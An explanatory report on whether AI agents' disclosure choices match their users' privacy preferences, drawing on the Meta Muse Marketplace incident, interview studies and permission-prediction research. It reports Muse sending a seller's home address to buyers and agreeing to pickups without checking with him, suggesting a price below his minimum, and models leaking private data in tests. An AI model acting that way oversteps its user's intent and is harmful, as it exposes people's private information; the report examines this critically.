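# Whether an AI agent's privacy-utility trade-off matches its user's choices, and how to check

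## What it means for an agent's trade-off to match a user's

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and data to act for someone, for example by reading a mailbox, sending messages, filling in forms or negotiating a price. Most of these tasks need some personal information. A clinic will not book an appointment without a name, and a colleague who isn't told why a meeting moved may take offence. So the agent decides in each message how much privacy risk to accept for how much benefit to the task. This balance is its privacy-utility trade-off. People make the same trade-off when they write their own messages, but they don't all make it the same way. Fidelity is the degree to which the agent's disclosure choices agree with those its user would make in the same situations. It differs from security because an agent can have low fidelity even when no one has attacked it and it stays within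 its permissions, as an incident from September 2026 illustrates.

### A home address on Facebook Marketplace

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that connects to a user's email, calendar and other apps. Late that month Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let it handle his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. Muse accepted an offer for a computer keyboard, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, an automated message from Robb's account told him that Robb was there, but Robb was out and didn't know about the deal. Wyatte Grantham-Philips reported the incident in the Associated Press story *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (19 October 2026), which also ran in the Los Angeles Times as *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026).

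Robb's first posts said the agent had shared his address without permission, and TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reported it that way. The account changed once Meta got involved. According to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, Muse had drafted a template message that included the pickup address, and Robb had ticked "allow always" instead of "allow one time". The agent then sent the message to everyone who made an offer. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* adds that Robb had supplied the address himself and that Meta's review found no breach of its privacy rules. Robb says the company promised to explain the scope of the permission more clearly.

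Nothing in the revised account suggests that Robb wanted the address to go out when it did. According to the Los Angeles Times version, he had expected Muse to check with him before it shared the address or accepted an offer, whatever he had allowed. Fidelity concerns which of the permitted actions the user would take. A standing permission to send a template covers sending it to one buyer who has agreed a price with Robb and to every stranger who names a figure, but he probably was not indifferent between the two.

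In another of Robb's listings, Muse seemed to suggest to a buyer that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged the error. Anyone with the log could see this fault because Robb's instruction was explicit. For the address, Robb had given only broad consent, and his expectation was unspoken. He stated the rule he needed afterwards, in a reply to Muse that TechRadar quotes: "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me."

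Meta's safeguards are based on permissions. According to Meta's later *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), every purchase needs approval, the user can let Muse take other steps without asking, and "Each yes covers only what you approved." A separate security agent compares Muse's actions and outgoing information with the permissions the user has granted. Robb's address would presumably have passed such a check, because he had granted the permission. When Reuters reported further complaints about Muse, in a story The Straits Times ran as *Not a-Muse-d!*, a Meta spokesman again said the agent reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant.

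That answer belongs to the notice-and-consent model of privacy protection. A year earlier, in *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) had argued that this model suits agents badly because users must make broad decisions up front about behaviour that only emerges later, and get little chance to adjust. Robb's ticked box fits this description closely, but a single case that made the news because it was alarming doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

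### Norms, calculations and personal rules

To judge whether a disclosure was wrong, much of the work on agents starts from contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The theory holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context, so no piece of information is private or public in itself. Five parameters describe a flow: the type of data, the person it concerns (the subject), the sender, the recipient, and the conditions of transmission.

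In Robb's case the data type was a home address, the subject was Robb, the sender was Muse writing from his account, and the recipient was a prospective buyer. All four would be the same in an ordinary sale, but the condition of transmission differed. Sellers normally give out a pickup address after they have agreed to a sale, and Robb had not agreed to one. A filter that looked only for sensitive data types would have either let this message through or also blocked every message giving an address for a legitimate pickup.

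A privacy norm is a group's shared expectation about which flows of information are appropriate. A privacy preference is what one person would accept in a given situation, and it may differ from the norm. *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which your friend's AI agent is about to message another friend about a traumatic experience you recently had. This is inappropriate by the general norm, but one study participant, who took the part of the person with the trauma, accepted two versions of the message that kept to generalities and refused two that went into detail. An agent that applied the norm would have withheld something this participant was comfortable with, while one that took consent to the topic as consent to any wording would have disclosed too much. The disclosure boundary is the line between the versions a person accepts and those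 the person refuses, and in this case the versions on both sides of it were about the same topic.

Two theories describe how people decide what to disclose. Privacy calculus theory holds that they weigh the benefit of disclosing against the risk. Communication privacy management theory holds that they keep personal rules about who may know what, and renegotiate them as information circulates and relationships change. The theories are partly compatible, but they give an agent different things to learn. If people calculate, the agent needs to know roughly how much risk they will accept for a given benefit. If they follow rules, it needs to know the rules, and some rules hold whatever the benefit, such as never telling an employer about a diagnosis. Guo and colleagues point out that users can't be expected to list all their rules in advance, because people form these boundaries implicitly, in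 response to the situation in front of them.

Zhang and colleagues put contextual integrity and privacy calculus into one formula. Let C be the context, described by the five parameters, and a an action the agent could take. The user has a hidden reward function R_user(C, a), which is positive when the benefit of the action outweighs its privacy risk for this particular user. The agent cannot see the function. It holds a probability distribution over the functions the user might have, given the history H of their interactions, and picks the action with the highest expected reward:

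a* = arg max_a E[ R_user(C, a) | H ]

Each piece of feedback updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. If the user rejects an action that would send location data to a shop, the candidate functions that give little weight to location privacy become less probable. The agent consults the user again when the context is new or the uncertainty is high, which is called escalation. This is a position paper without an experiment, so the formula describes what an aligned agent would have to do but is not evidence that any agent does it.

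### Which preference counts

The formula treats everything the user says or does as a noisy sign of one underlying reward. But what a person says and what they do can conflict, and then someone has to decide which the agent should match. A stated preference is what a person says they want, an observed preference is what they choose, and a considered preference is what they endorse after reflection.

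Robb is a fairly clear example. His observed preference was "allow always", the box he had ticked. His stated preference, in an angry message that night, was that Muse should never agree to a pickup without checking. We do not know his considered preference. He largely disconnected Muse from his apps but later said he would consider switching it back on, so the message may not reflect what he would want on reflection. He might, for example, let Muse send his address without asking him if he had already approved the buyer's offer. Muse acted faithfully to his observed preference but not to his stated one, so a fidelity score means little unless we know which preference was used as the standard.

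None of them is safe to rely on by itself. Statements are easy to collect, but people who say they value their privacy often share their data anyway. Researchers call this the privacy paradox, and Guo and colleagues trace it to limited awareness and the benefits people see in sharing. A general statement may also miss the case that matters. For example, Robb could have written his agent a page of instructions without mentioning pickups.

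Choices are closer to conduct, but the interface also shapes them. Zhang and colleagues describe privacy fatigue, in which the effort of managing settings makes people give up, and a click from someone in that state reflects tiredness as much as preference. The magazine columnist Jason Aten found that Muse had read his text messages although he believed he had refused access. A Meta executive replied that message syncing is opt-in. If Aten did opt in by clicking something without realizing it, a strict observed-preference standard would count the agent as faithful to him, which can't be right. Engadget reports that Aten thought the design would be bad even if Meta's account were true.

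A user's considered preferences are the most plausible account of what the user really wants, but nobody will reflect on each of the dozens of small disclosures an agent may make in a day. Reflection also needs prompting. Privacy preferences are malleable, as Guo and colleagues note, and designers can shift them by how they frame an interaction. A conversation meant to help someone think also frames the choice, so it may create some of the preferences the user ends up with. The considered preference still seems the right target for a disclosure that nobody can take back, such as a home address. For routine messages, a long record of choices that the user did not regret is probably good enough.

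### A worked example

The numbers in the following example are invented. An agent has to explain to a colleague why its user will miss a meeting, and it can choose from three messages. Each has a benefit (how well it smooths things over) and a privacy risk. A message's score is its benefit minus w times its risk, where the trade-off weight w is the amount of benefit needed to offset one unit of privacy risk.

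| Message | Benefit | Risk | Score | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "unavailable" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "medical appointment" | 5 | 1 | 5 − w | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| the exact diagnosis | 6 | 4 | 6 − 4w | 4 | −4 |

"Medical appointment" beats "unavailable" when 5 − w > 2, or w < 3. It beats the diagnosis when 5 − w > 6 − 4w, or w > 1/3. Anyone with a weight between 1/3 and 3 therefore chooses "medical appointment". If the agent's weight is 0.5 and its user's is 2.5, both make that choice, and the user has no reason to suspect that the agent gives privacy risk only one-fifth of the weight the user does.

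Now the colleague asks which clinic it is. If answering has a benefit of 1 and a risk of 1, it scores 1 − w, while declining to answer scores 0. Answering scores 0.5 with the agent's w, so the agent names the clinic, but it scores −1.5 with the user's w, so the user would have declined to answer.

A user who picks "medical appointment" in the first choice has a weight between 1/3 and 3, a ninefold range. The clinic question splits that range at 1, but many other questions would not narrow it at all. For example, if a request has benefit 5 and risk 1, everyone whose weight is below 5 discloses, which includes everyone in the range. The agent and user could agree on a hundred such requests, and we would know no more about the user's weight than before. Agreement on a few choices, or on many easy ones, therefore does not identify the trade-off. Identifying it requires cases near the point where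 the user would hesitate, and enough of them to estimate the weight statistically.

A user who follows a rule never to disclose a diagnosis at work would also pick "medical appointment", so the choice doesn't show whether a user is applying a weight or a rule. If the benefit of disclosing the diagnosis rises from 6 to 60, the user with w = 2.5 discloses it, since 60 − 10 is far more than 2.5, but the user with the rule still refuses.

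Because w is multiplied by risk, an agent that has exactly its user's weight but rates every risk at half its size will act just like an agent with half the weight. The outcome therefore doesn't show whether Muse gave Robb's privacy too little weight, underrated the danger of a stranger having a home address, or filled in a template without weighing anything. These problems would need different remedies, since a better estimate of the weight wouldn't help an agent that misjudges the risk.

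The example also shows why an agent would escalate by asking the user. Suppose an agent has seen its user choose "medical appointment" once, and treats all weights between 1/3 and 3 as equally likely. The average weight is 5/3, so naming the clinic has an expected score of −2/3, and the agent declines under the expected-reward rule above. That is right for a user with a weight of 2.5 but wrong for a user with a weight of 0.5. Asking interrupts the user, but it avoids the error, and the answer narrows the interval for next time.

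### What "internal" can mean

An agent's internal trade-off can be understood in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, which the phrase suggests, the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) would contain a quantity that represents the weight w, and changing that quantity would change what the agent discloses. In the weak sense, the agent's choices only follow a pattern, as if a weight governed them, and w is an observer's summary of that pattern.

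For privacy, the closest thing to evidence in the strong sense comes from *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026), which examined four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, separated appropriate from inappropriate flows of information almost perfectly on synthetic examples. Yet one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios. A probe shows only that an observer can read the distinction from the activations, and the model may not use it. The researchers therefore found directions in the activations that correspond to data type, recipient and condition of transmission, and pushed the model along all of them together. This reduced the leakage to 5%.

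This is good evidence that a representation of norms inside these models bears on disclosure. But the experiment did not test for a trade-off weight, since it had no user with their own preferences and no measure of benefit. The models are also small and old compared with those that run consumer agents in 2026.

A weight proper appears in economics. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated the risk aversion of twelve models by having each pick one asset from a menu that listed expected returns and standard deviations. Before a model emits a token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a score u for every candidate, and chooses candidate i with probability

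P(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

where τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. In open-weight models Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly, and in closed models they inferred them from repeated choices. Every model turned out risk averse, to a degree that varied between developers. It is tempting to call this an internal weight. But the scores belong to the last step before the output, and the single number for risk aversion comes from fitting an assumed utility function to them. That is a careful description of behaviour, taken from a very good vantage point.

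The models' preferences were also not fully stable. Moving an option to another place in the menu, or adding a third asset that was plainly worse, changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The order of preference mostly held, and the instability was visible only when the model was nearly indifferent between the options. This matters for privacy because those close cases reveal how much weight an agent gives to privacy relative to utility.

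Other studies disagree on how much stability to expect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single utility ranking to the pairwise choices of each of seven models and predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, although its subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap". Ajayi and Chowdhury (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied the content of such forced choices step by step and found significant incoherence even in the most capable models, though less when the models had time to reason. Both results could hold if models answer consistently while the question format stays the same but less consistently once the details change, though this is a guess. Neither paper concerns disclosure. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) also cites earlier comparisons which found that models' stated preferences diverge substantially from their choices.

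The weak sense is enough for the user to judge what has already happened, because the buyer is at the door whether or not Muse represents a weight. The strong sense matters for predicting what Muse will disclose. If a stable internal weight drives disclosure, we can learn something about Marketplace sales by testing Muse on work emails, but if there is only a pattern, we may need to test each new setting separately.

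### Counting the two errors apart

An agent can depart from its user's choice by over-sharing, which is disclosing what the user would withhold, or by over-withholding, which is leaving out what the user would share. The absence example shows what happens when one figure combines both errors. Suppose the scores in the table feed into the probability formula above at a temperature of 1, and the user wants "medical appointment" every time.

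| Agent | "unavailable" | "medical appointment" | the exact diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5 | 5% | 59% | 36% |
| w = 2.5 | 38% | 62% | 0.1% |

The two agents match the user's choices at nearly the same rate, 59% and 62%. But one reveals the diagnosis in more than a third of cases, and the other sends the colleague only a curt "unavailable" about as often. The disclosure can't be undone, while a follow-up message can make up for a curt reply.

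Counting only leaks is no better, because an agent that always answers "unavailable" never leaks but is nearly useless. Wang and colleagues guard against this with a compliance rate that also penalises refusals where sharing was appropriate. They point out that a model could also reduce its leakage by producing garbled text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the leakage rate of 42.5% and the compliance rate of 57.5% add up to 100%, so all of the model's errors were leaks rather than undue refusals. Half of the 200 scenarios called for sharing. If leaks could occur only in the other half, as the definition implies, the model leaked in 85 of the 100 scenarios where it should have withheld information.

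*POLAR-Bench* (2026), a test of privacy-utility trade-offs in agents, likewise reports separate scores for privacy and utility. Utility scores varied much less than privacy scores across different ways of writing the privacy policy the agent had to follow, so agents with similar task success may differ in what they disclose. Agents scored lowest on both measures when the policy called for partial or abstracted disclosure, though the type of policy made no difference for the stronger models. "Medical appointment" is a partial disclosure of this kind, which may be the hardest for weaker models to get right.

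Combining the two error rates into a single number requires deciding how many over-withholdings are as bad as one over-sharing. Users who weigh privacy and utility differently will choose different ratios, so a benchmark that fixes one ratio for everyone applies its designers' trade-off instead of the user's.

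## What interviews reveal about users' privacy choices

Interviews are the most direct way to learn how someone weighs privacy against usefulness. They can cover the reasons for a choice as well as the choice itself, and an agent needs those reasons in situations its user has never faced. But people may not know their reasons, or their reasons may rest on false beliefs about where their data goes. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) found both problems when they interviewed 19 chatbot users about what they disclose and why.

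### Nineteen users and their chat histories

Before the interviews, the researchers looked at what people had typed into ChatGPT, using a dataset of about 50,000 conversations that users of a browser extension had shared between December 2022 and March 2023. Software flagged the conversations that seemed to contain names, phone numbers or other identifying details, and the researchers read 200 of these, taking more from the heavily flagged ones. Of the 200, 106 did contain such information, but because the sample was not random, this share is a poor guide to how often people disclose it in general.

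Some of the disclosures served no purpose, such as the two phone numbers one user left in code they wanted help with. Other disclosures built up gradually, as when a user set ChatGPT up as a therapist and answered each round of advice with more detail. Many involved other people. One user pasted in an email exchange about poor living conditions that included the names and phone numbers of both correspondents.

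Logs like these don't show why people disclosed what they did, so in July and August 2023 the team interviewed 18 ChatGPT users and one user of Bing's chatbot. The team recruited them through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and through their own social networks. They mostly chose people who used a chatbot at least once a week, and they kept the word "privacy" out of the recruitment material to avoid attracting unusually cautious people.

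Each participant brought at least three of their own conversations containing personal data, with anything they didn't want to show blanked out. The interviewer asked what they had wanted from each conversation, what they had blanked out and why, whether sharing the data had worried them, and what they had done about it. Participants then drew a diagram of how they thought the system handled their input. The interviewer explained how it really worked, then asked about privacy settings. Participants therefore knew more about the system when they gave these later answers than when they had made their choices.

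Two researchers independently labelled the same six interviews, merged their labels into a codebook of 195 codes, and then divided the other 13 interviews between them. The final codebook had 62 codes in six themes. The researchers did not calculate how often they agreed, because their goal was to identify themes and not to reach consensus. The counts below therefore depend on labels whose consistency between coders was not measured.

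### How people handled the trade-off

Eight participants accepted the privacy risk to get the benefit. One woman gave ChatGPT her detailed work history because it could not improve her résumé otherwise, and another participant called the exchange "a fair game". Five avoided some tasks altogether. A man who wanted financial advice never felt comfortable entering his family's income, so he asked in general terms, got a less helpful answer and gave up. Fifteen compromised by editing what they typed. They left out names, replaced details with placeholders, asked only general questions or lied. One woman who wanted career advice named a different college in the same university system as her own.

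Three people appear in all of these groups. A single trade-off weight could still describe each of them if they saw some tasks as much riskier than others. But it would be a mistake to sort users into "open" and "private" types and give each type a matching agent.

Some of the participants' reasons look more like the rules of communication privacy management theory than like weighing privacy against utility. Two participants objected to sharing other people's information without consent, saying it was not their decision to make. Five were careful with work data because of company policies or non-disclosure agreements. A more useful answer from the chatbot would presumably not have changed these reasons. Another participant had uploaded research data that included people's full names, yet she disliked the idea of someone else doing the same with hers. An agent that learned only from her uploads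 would misjudge her wishes about her own data.

Convenience also mattered, and an observer could mistake it for concern about privacy. The woman with the résumé pasted in only parts of it, explaining to the interviewer that there were too many words to select and that she was "kind of lazy".

### Choices based on mistaken beliefs

Participants based many of these decisions on a mistaken idea of how the system works. Eight thought ChatGPT answered by searching the internet or a database and combining what it found. Four had little idea how it produced answers, and one of them described the process as a kind of magic. The six who understood that a trained model generates the answer word by word all had technical backgrounds.

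Beliefs about training had a more direct effect on privacy. Eight participants thought the company used their input only to judge whether an answer was good. They struggled to see how a model could memorise something they had typed, such as a zip code, and repeat it to a stranger. Only three of the 19 brought up memorisation before the interviewer did. After hearing about it, four of the other 16 were surprised and more worried, and three of those four said they might change what they share. Most of the rest stayed unconcerned, often because they believed they had not shared anything sensitive or couldn't imagine such a leak.

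Correcting the belief did not change most people's stated preferences, but it did change those of a quarter of the people who had not raised the risk themselves. An agent that copied that quarter's earlier choices would match their observed preferences but probably not their considered ones.

Settings were an even poorer guide. Fourteen participants did not know that they could stop OpenAI from training on their conversations. The switch that most of them could find also turned off their chat history. A separate form let users opt out and keep their history, but OpenAI linked to it only from a help article, and none of the participants found it. Account settings would therefore have appeared to show consent to training from people who had never considered the question.

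These details are from August 2023. By that November, OpenAI had disabled the form and was directing users to a privacy portal, so the findings about the interface are out of date. A larger difference is that the participants were deciding what to tell a chatbot and mostly worried about the company behind it, while an agent like Muse decides what to tell a buyer or a colleague. Under contextual integrity, a change of recipient can make the same flow inappropriate, so a person's willingness to give ChatGPT a résumé doesn't show that they would let an agent send it to someone else. The kinds of reasons people gave, such as duties to others, effort and resignation, seem more likely to still apply.

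### What people would hand over to an agent

Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, asked about privacy across all the apps on a person's phone. Unlike the ChatGPT researchers, they recruited people who had already reported privacy concerns. In 12 interviews of 45 minutes, participants opened the apps that worried them most and went through what they had entered. Xu and Li found nine challenges:

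- **Across apps:** people could not see where their data went, could not judge the risks of an app, were identifiable from details scattered over several services, and met different privacy settings on each platform.
- **Over time:** they had left more traces than they could keep track of, had changed their minds about old posts, and had no way to make old data expire.
- **Between people:** their posts involved others who had not agreed, and they wanted to choose an audience person by person instead of using a platform's categories.

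The researchers then drew up nine concepts for agents that might help, and 116 US participants each saw three of them as storyboards and ranked the three. From these partial rankings Xu and Li estimated an overall order with the Plackett-Luce model, which assigns each concept i a worth v_i. The probability that a participant prefers concept i to concept j is then

P(i over j) = v_i / (v_i + v_j)

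| Rank | Concept | What it does | Acts before or after sharing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Digital Identity Manager | Shows what is publicly known about the user and suggests ways to be less identifiable | After | Agent, with the user confirming key decisions |
| 2 | Dynamic Privacy Preference Agent | Learns the user's changing preferences and applies them to old data | After | Agent |
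| 3 | History Sweeper | Deletes past input at intervals the user sets | After | Agent |
| 4 | Post Central Manager | Learns who should see which posts and distributes them | Before | Agent |
| 5 | Summary Bot | Regularly summarises what the user has entered across apps | After | User |
| 6 | Contextual Strategy Bot | Suggests settings for the content, platform and audience | Before | User |
| 7 | App Dictionary | Explains the privacy risks of apps in simple language | Before | User |
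| 8 | Auto Redactor | Edits text and obscures parts of pictures | Before | Agent, with the user confirming key decisions |
| 9 | Simulated Privacy Community | Simulates other people's preferences to help protect their privacy | Before | Agent, with the user confirming key decisions |

The top three concepts had an 80%, 75% and 75% chance of beating the one in last place. By the formula, the winner has four times the worth of the last concept, and the next two have about three times. The winner would therefore beat either of them only about 57% of the time (4/7), so its lead is fairly small.

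Xu and Li conclude that people want help after sharing and will give an agent a good deal of autonomy to get it. The table supports the conclusion about timing better than the one about autonomy. The three fully autonomous concepts did well, but three concepts that left every action to the user ranked just above the bottom two, which gave the agent more power. The concepts also differ in many other ways, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of control. In written answers, some participants said they trusted an agent to make fewer mistakes than they would. Others wanted to choose what the Auto Redactor censored, or thought that control over their posts was too much power for one app.

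The survey had told participants to assume that every concept was technically feasible, which removes a main reason for wanting control. The ranking question printed in the paper also asks about privacy needs "in your smart home", although the study was about phone apps. The phrase may be left over from another survey, but it leaves us less certain what people were ranking.

The preference for cleaning up afterwards is not much help with an agent that writes messages. A History Sweeper could have deleted Matt Robb's address from the Facebook Marketplace chat, but the buyer who came to his door would still have known it.

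*AI Delegates with a Dual Focus* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study that dealt more directly with agents that speak for someone. The team, which included Microsoft researchers, surveyed 70 people instead of interviewing them. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it would be for an AI delegate to stand in for them in 12 kinds of task and with 20 kinds of people. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to group the 32 items by score. The median was about 2 for items about family, close friends and private matters, about 3.5 for colleagues and ordinary friends, and about 4 for strangers, customers and errands. Consulting a doctor fell in the lowest group and booking a doctor's appointment in the highest.

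The question required people to assume that the delegate could "completely replicate your decision-making and behavioral characteristics", which this report calls perfect fidelity. People still did not want it to talk to their parents or partners. The researchers attributed this to concerns about privacy and trust, but the survey did not include a question about reasons, which an interviewer could have asked. A delegate that decides exactly as I would shouldn't disclose anything I wouldn't, so perhaps people felt that they ought to make such decisions themselves. The survey also rated tasks and relationships separately, so it doesn't show whether someone would let a delegate arrange a dinner with their spouse but not discuss an illness.

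The team then built a delegate that weighs the social benefit of a disclosure against its risk before replying. Fifty people read five conversations and compared its replies with those of a simpler delegate. In the three conversations where the other party asked for unnecessary information, they rated the appropriateness of its replies at 4.11 out of 5, against 3.35 for the simpler delegate. A language model judging a larger set of such conversations had scored the simpler delegate slightly higher, at 4.80 against 4.73. The two comparisons used different conversations, but the reversal is still a reason not to substitute a model's ratings for people's. The human ratings are limited too, because they concerned disclosures about invented users. They measure how well the replies fit a general norm, rather than how well they match anyone's own preferences.

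### From reasons to predictions

A researcher can use an interview to check an agent only if it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong. The interviewer would ask the user about specific cases, preferably real ones, and the reasons for each decision. The researcher would then use those reasons to predict what the user will do in cases the interview did not cover, and write the predictions down before finding out what the user does. Giving the agent the same cases shows whether its choices match the user's, and the user's reasons help explain any differences.

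If the woman who pasted in part of her résumé did so to save effort, she should share the whole document once she can upload it with one click, whereas if she was protecting her privacy, she should still cut it down. Another participant in the same study uploaded whole PDFs to a different chatbot because it made this easy, which gives some support to the first prediction. But nobody tested what the woman with the résumé would do if she had an upload button.

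The predictions should also be compared with guesses based on what most people do. If the predictions are right in 16 of 20 new cases and those guesses are right in 15, the interview has added almost nothing about this particular person. Twenty cases are also too few to estimate accuracy precisely. With 16 correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 56% to 94%. The errors should be split into over-sharing and over-withholding, for the reasons given earlier.

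None of the studies described so far took this last step. Li and Menard (2025), in *Balancing Value and Control*, propose a design that comes close. Researchers would first have people think aloud while using an agent, then interview them to learn the words they use, their boundary rules, and how they see benefits, risks and control. The researchers would build a survey from this language, have people complete a real task through an agent, and compare their stated willingness to disclose with what they actually disclose. The design covers both low- and high-sensitivity areas. It has no results, and as described it measures willingness to disclose in general, so it would still need predictions for each person to test fidelity.

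Sessions with a working agent are practical, at least on a small scale. For *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), researchers had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an agent that can send emails, write files and run commands, on tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility. They asked whether users are unhappy because the agent makes errors or because it oversteps what they thought they had authorised. Robb was unhappy because his agent overstepped, which he discovered only through a real sale.

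### How far to trust the reasons

Hypothetical questions are the most obvious weakness. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which everyday tasks people would give to an agent, warns that stated preferences may change once users experience real errors, benefits or costs. It asked only respondents who were at least somewhat willing to involve AI to explain their reasons in an open question, so it tells us little about why others refuse. The ChatGPT interviews partly avoid the problem of hypothetical questions because they started from real conversations, but participants chose which ones to show. One eligible person withdrew because of concerns about sharing sensitive data, and that person's reasons would have been among the most useful.

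Interview samples of 19 and 12 people are tolerable for listing users' considerations, although neither sample was random, but they are useless for estimating how common each consideration is. If one user in ten has a certain consideration in mind, a random sample of 19 will miss it about 14% of the time (0.9¹⁹), and a random sample of 12 about 28% of the time. For one user's agent, the number of decisions the interview covers matters more than the number of people interviewed, and three conversations are very few.

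A harder problem is that the interview itself may create the reasons participants give. One of Xu and Li's participants said she had thought about her old data only because she took part in the study. She found all her previous addresses in an app and resolved to set aside time for a clean-up. In the ChatGPT study, many people wanted to opt out of training minutes after learning that they could, including one who said she knew that nothing bad would happen. Neither study checked whether participants acted on these intentions. The interview helped the woman with the old addresses find a considered preference if she went on to delete her data. But if she soon forgot about it, an agent that started deleting data because of the interview would have been acting on a passing mood. Asking participants again a few weeks later would help distinguish lasting preferences from passing ones, as would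 the test on new cases.

Records of people's choices can cover more people than interviews can. *PrivacySIM* (2026), for example, describes one dataset with the permission decisions of 203 adults. But a record contains only what its designers thought to collect. A chat log would not show the income that the man who gave up on financial advice chose not to type. It would show that one of the women in the ChatGPT study had disclosed her weight to get a diet and exercise plan, but not that the number she gave was false.

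## Learning a user's trade-off from permission decisions

When an agent asks whether it may use a piece of data, the user's answer shows something about how they weigh privacy against usefulness. These answers take seconds to give and accumulate during ordinary use. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict people's answers from their earlier ones, so that an agent could ask less often. Their best predictor was right about 85% of the time. But an agent can predict an answer without knowing the trade-off behind it, and how a prompt presents the choice can change the answer.

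### A simulated assistant that asks for too much

The researchers built a website where people trained an imaginary personal assistant. They recruited 205 US adults through Prolific and removed two for invalid responses. Participants picked the tools and data the assistant would need for five tasks, and answered 20 questions about permissions. A language model drafted the tasks, which covered eight areas such as travel, health and finance, and three team members reviewed them.

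For each piece of data, participants chose one of four answers: "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time", or "never share". The answers recorded both what people wanted now and whether the assistant could decide by itself in future. In five of the 20 questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task did not need. Every question included a warning that this might happen.

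Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* reported several figures from the study, some of which do not match the paper.

| Press figure | What the paper supports |
|---|---|
| About 95% of participants chose automatic sharing at least once | Probably 83%. The paper gives 95.1% and, two sentences later, 82.8%. The higher figure seems to count everyone who chose either "always" or "never" at least once. |
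| About 90% shared unneeded data in at least some scenarios | 97% did so at least once, and 90% did so for at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. |
| About 56% of participants chose automatic sharing in entertainment, and 22% in finance | 55.6% and 22.2%, but these are average shares of decisions, not of people. |
| Participants withheld Social Security numbers almost half the time | Yes, 46.3%. |

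These participants chose to share unneeded data, which makes their sharing different from over-sharing by an agent, but they had often misjudged what the task required. They shared an unneeded item about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time when they recognised it as unneeded. An agent that learned from the choices they made under that mistaken belief would match their observed preferences but also copy their mistake.

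Wu and colleagues also conclude that people become more cautious when an agent makes mistakes. The proportion who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% on the ordinary questions to 79% on those with unneeded data, even though only five questions had unneeded data and people therefore had fewer chances to choose it. The proportion who chose "always share" at least once fell from 83% to 74%, but this is weaker evidence because people had fewer chances to choose that too.

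### Three ways to predict the next answer

The first predictor used in-context learning, which adapts a model by putting examples in its prompt. The researchers gave o3-mini, an OpenAI language model, the user's age range, education, gender, familiarity with AI and attitude to privacy. They also gave it the user's past decisions, each with the task, the tool, the data type and the user's answer. The model then predicted whether the user would grant a new request and gave a confidence level for its prediction.

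The second predictor used collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products that similar customers liked. It starts from a table of decisions with a row for each user and a column for each request, in which most cells may be empty. The software gives every user and every request a list of numbers, then repeatedly averages information between users and the requests they answered, so that people who answer alike end up with similar lists. To fill an empty cell, it multiplies each of the user's numbers by the request's corresponding number and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, it predicts that the user would grant the request. Because it relies on other people's answers, it cannot predict decisions about a data type that nobody has been asked about.

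The hybrid predictor added the collaborative filter's most confident predictions to the language model's prompt as extra examples. These predictions covered 35% of requests. Adding the less confident ones made the hybrid worse.

The researchers split the questions people had answered into five parts and tested the predictors on each part after training them on the other four. They used only "always share" and "never share" answers, from the 181 participants who had given such answers in at least five scenarios. This left 5,244 grants and 2,319 refusals. In the table, the over-sharing rate is the percentage of refusals that the predictor got wrong, and the over-withholding rate is the percentage of grants it got wrong. The last two columns give the results when each predictor answered only above a strict confidence threshold.

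| Predictor | Accuracy | Over-sharing | Over-withholding | Accuracy above threshold | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own history | 84.4% | 17.9% | 14.6% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Similar users | 83.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Hybrid | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

Always sharing would have been right 69.3% of the time, because most of the answers were grants. The hybrid makes about half as many errors. It is only 0.7 percentage points more accurate than the predictor that uses just the user's own history, a difference no larger than the margin of error Wu and colleagues report for that predictor.

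With the threshold, the hybrid is right 94.4% of the time but passes 74% of requests back to the user, which is a lot for a system meant to reduce interruptions. The collaborative filter was slightly more accurate and passed back slightly fewer requests, without reading the user's description. This may be because a language model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. The clearest cases may also be those where nearly everyone agrees, so other people's answers are enough.

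Results by data type support the second reason. The hybrid was right every time about fitness goals and hobbies, which almost all participants treated alike. For payment details, where participants disagreed, it was right only 59.1% of the time and refused 87.5% of the requests that users would have granted. We learn the most about an individual's trade-off from these contested cases.

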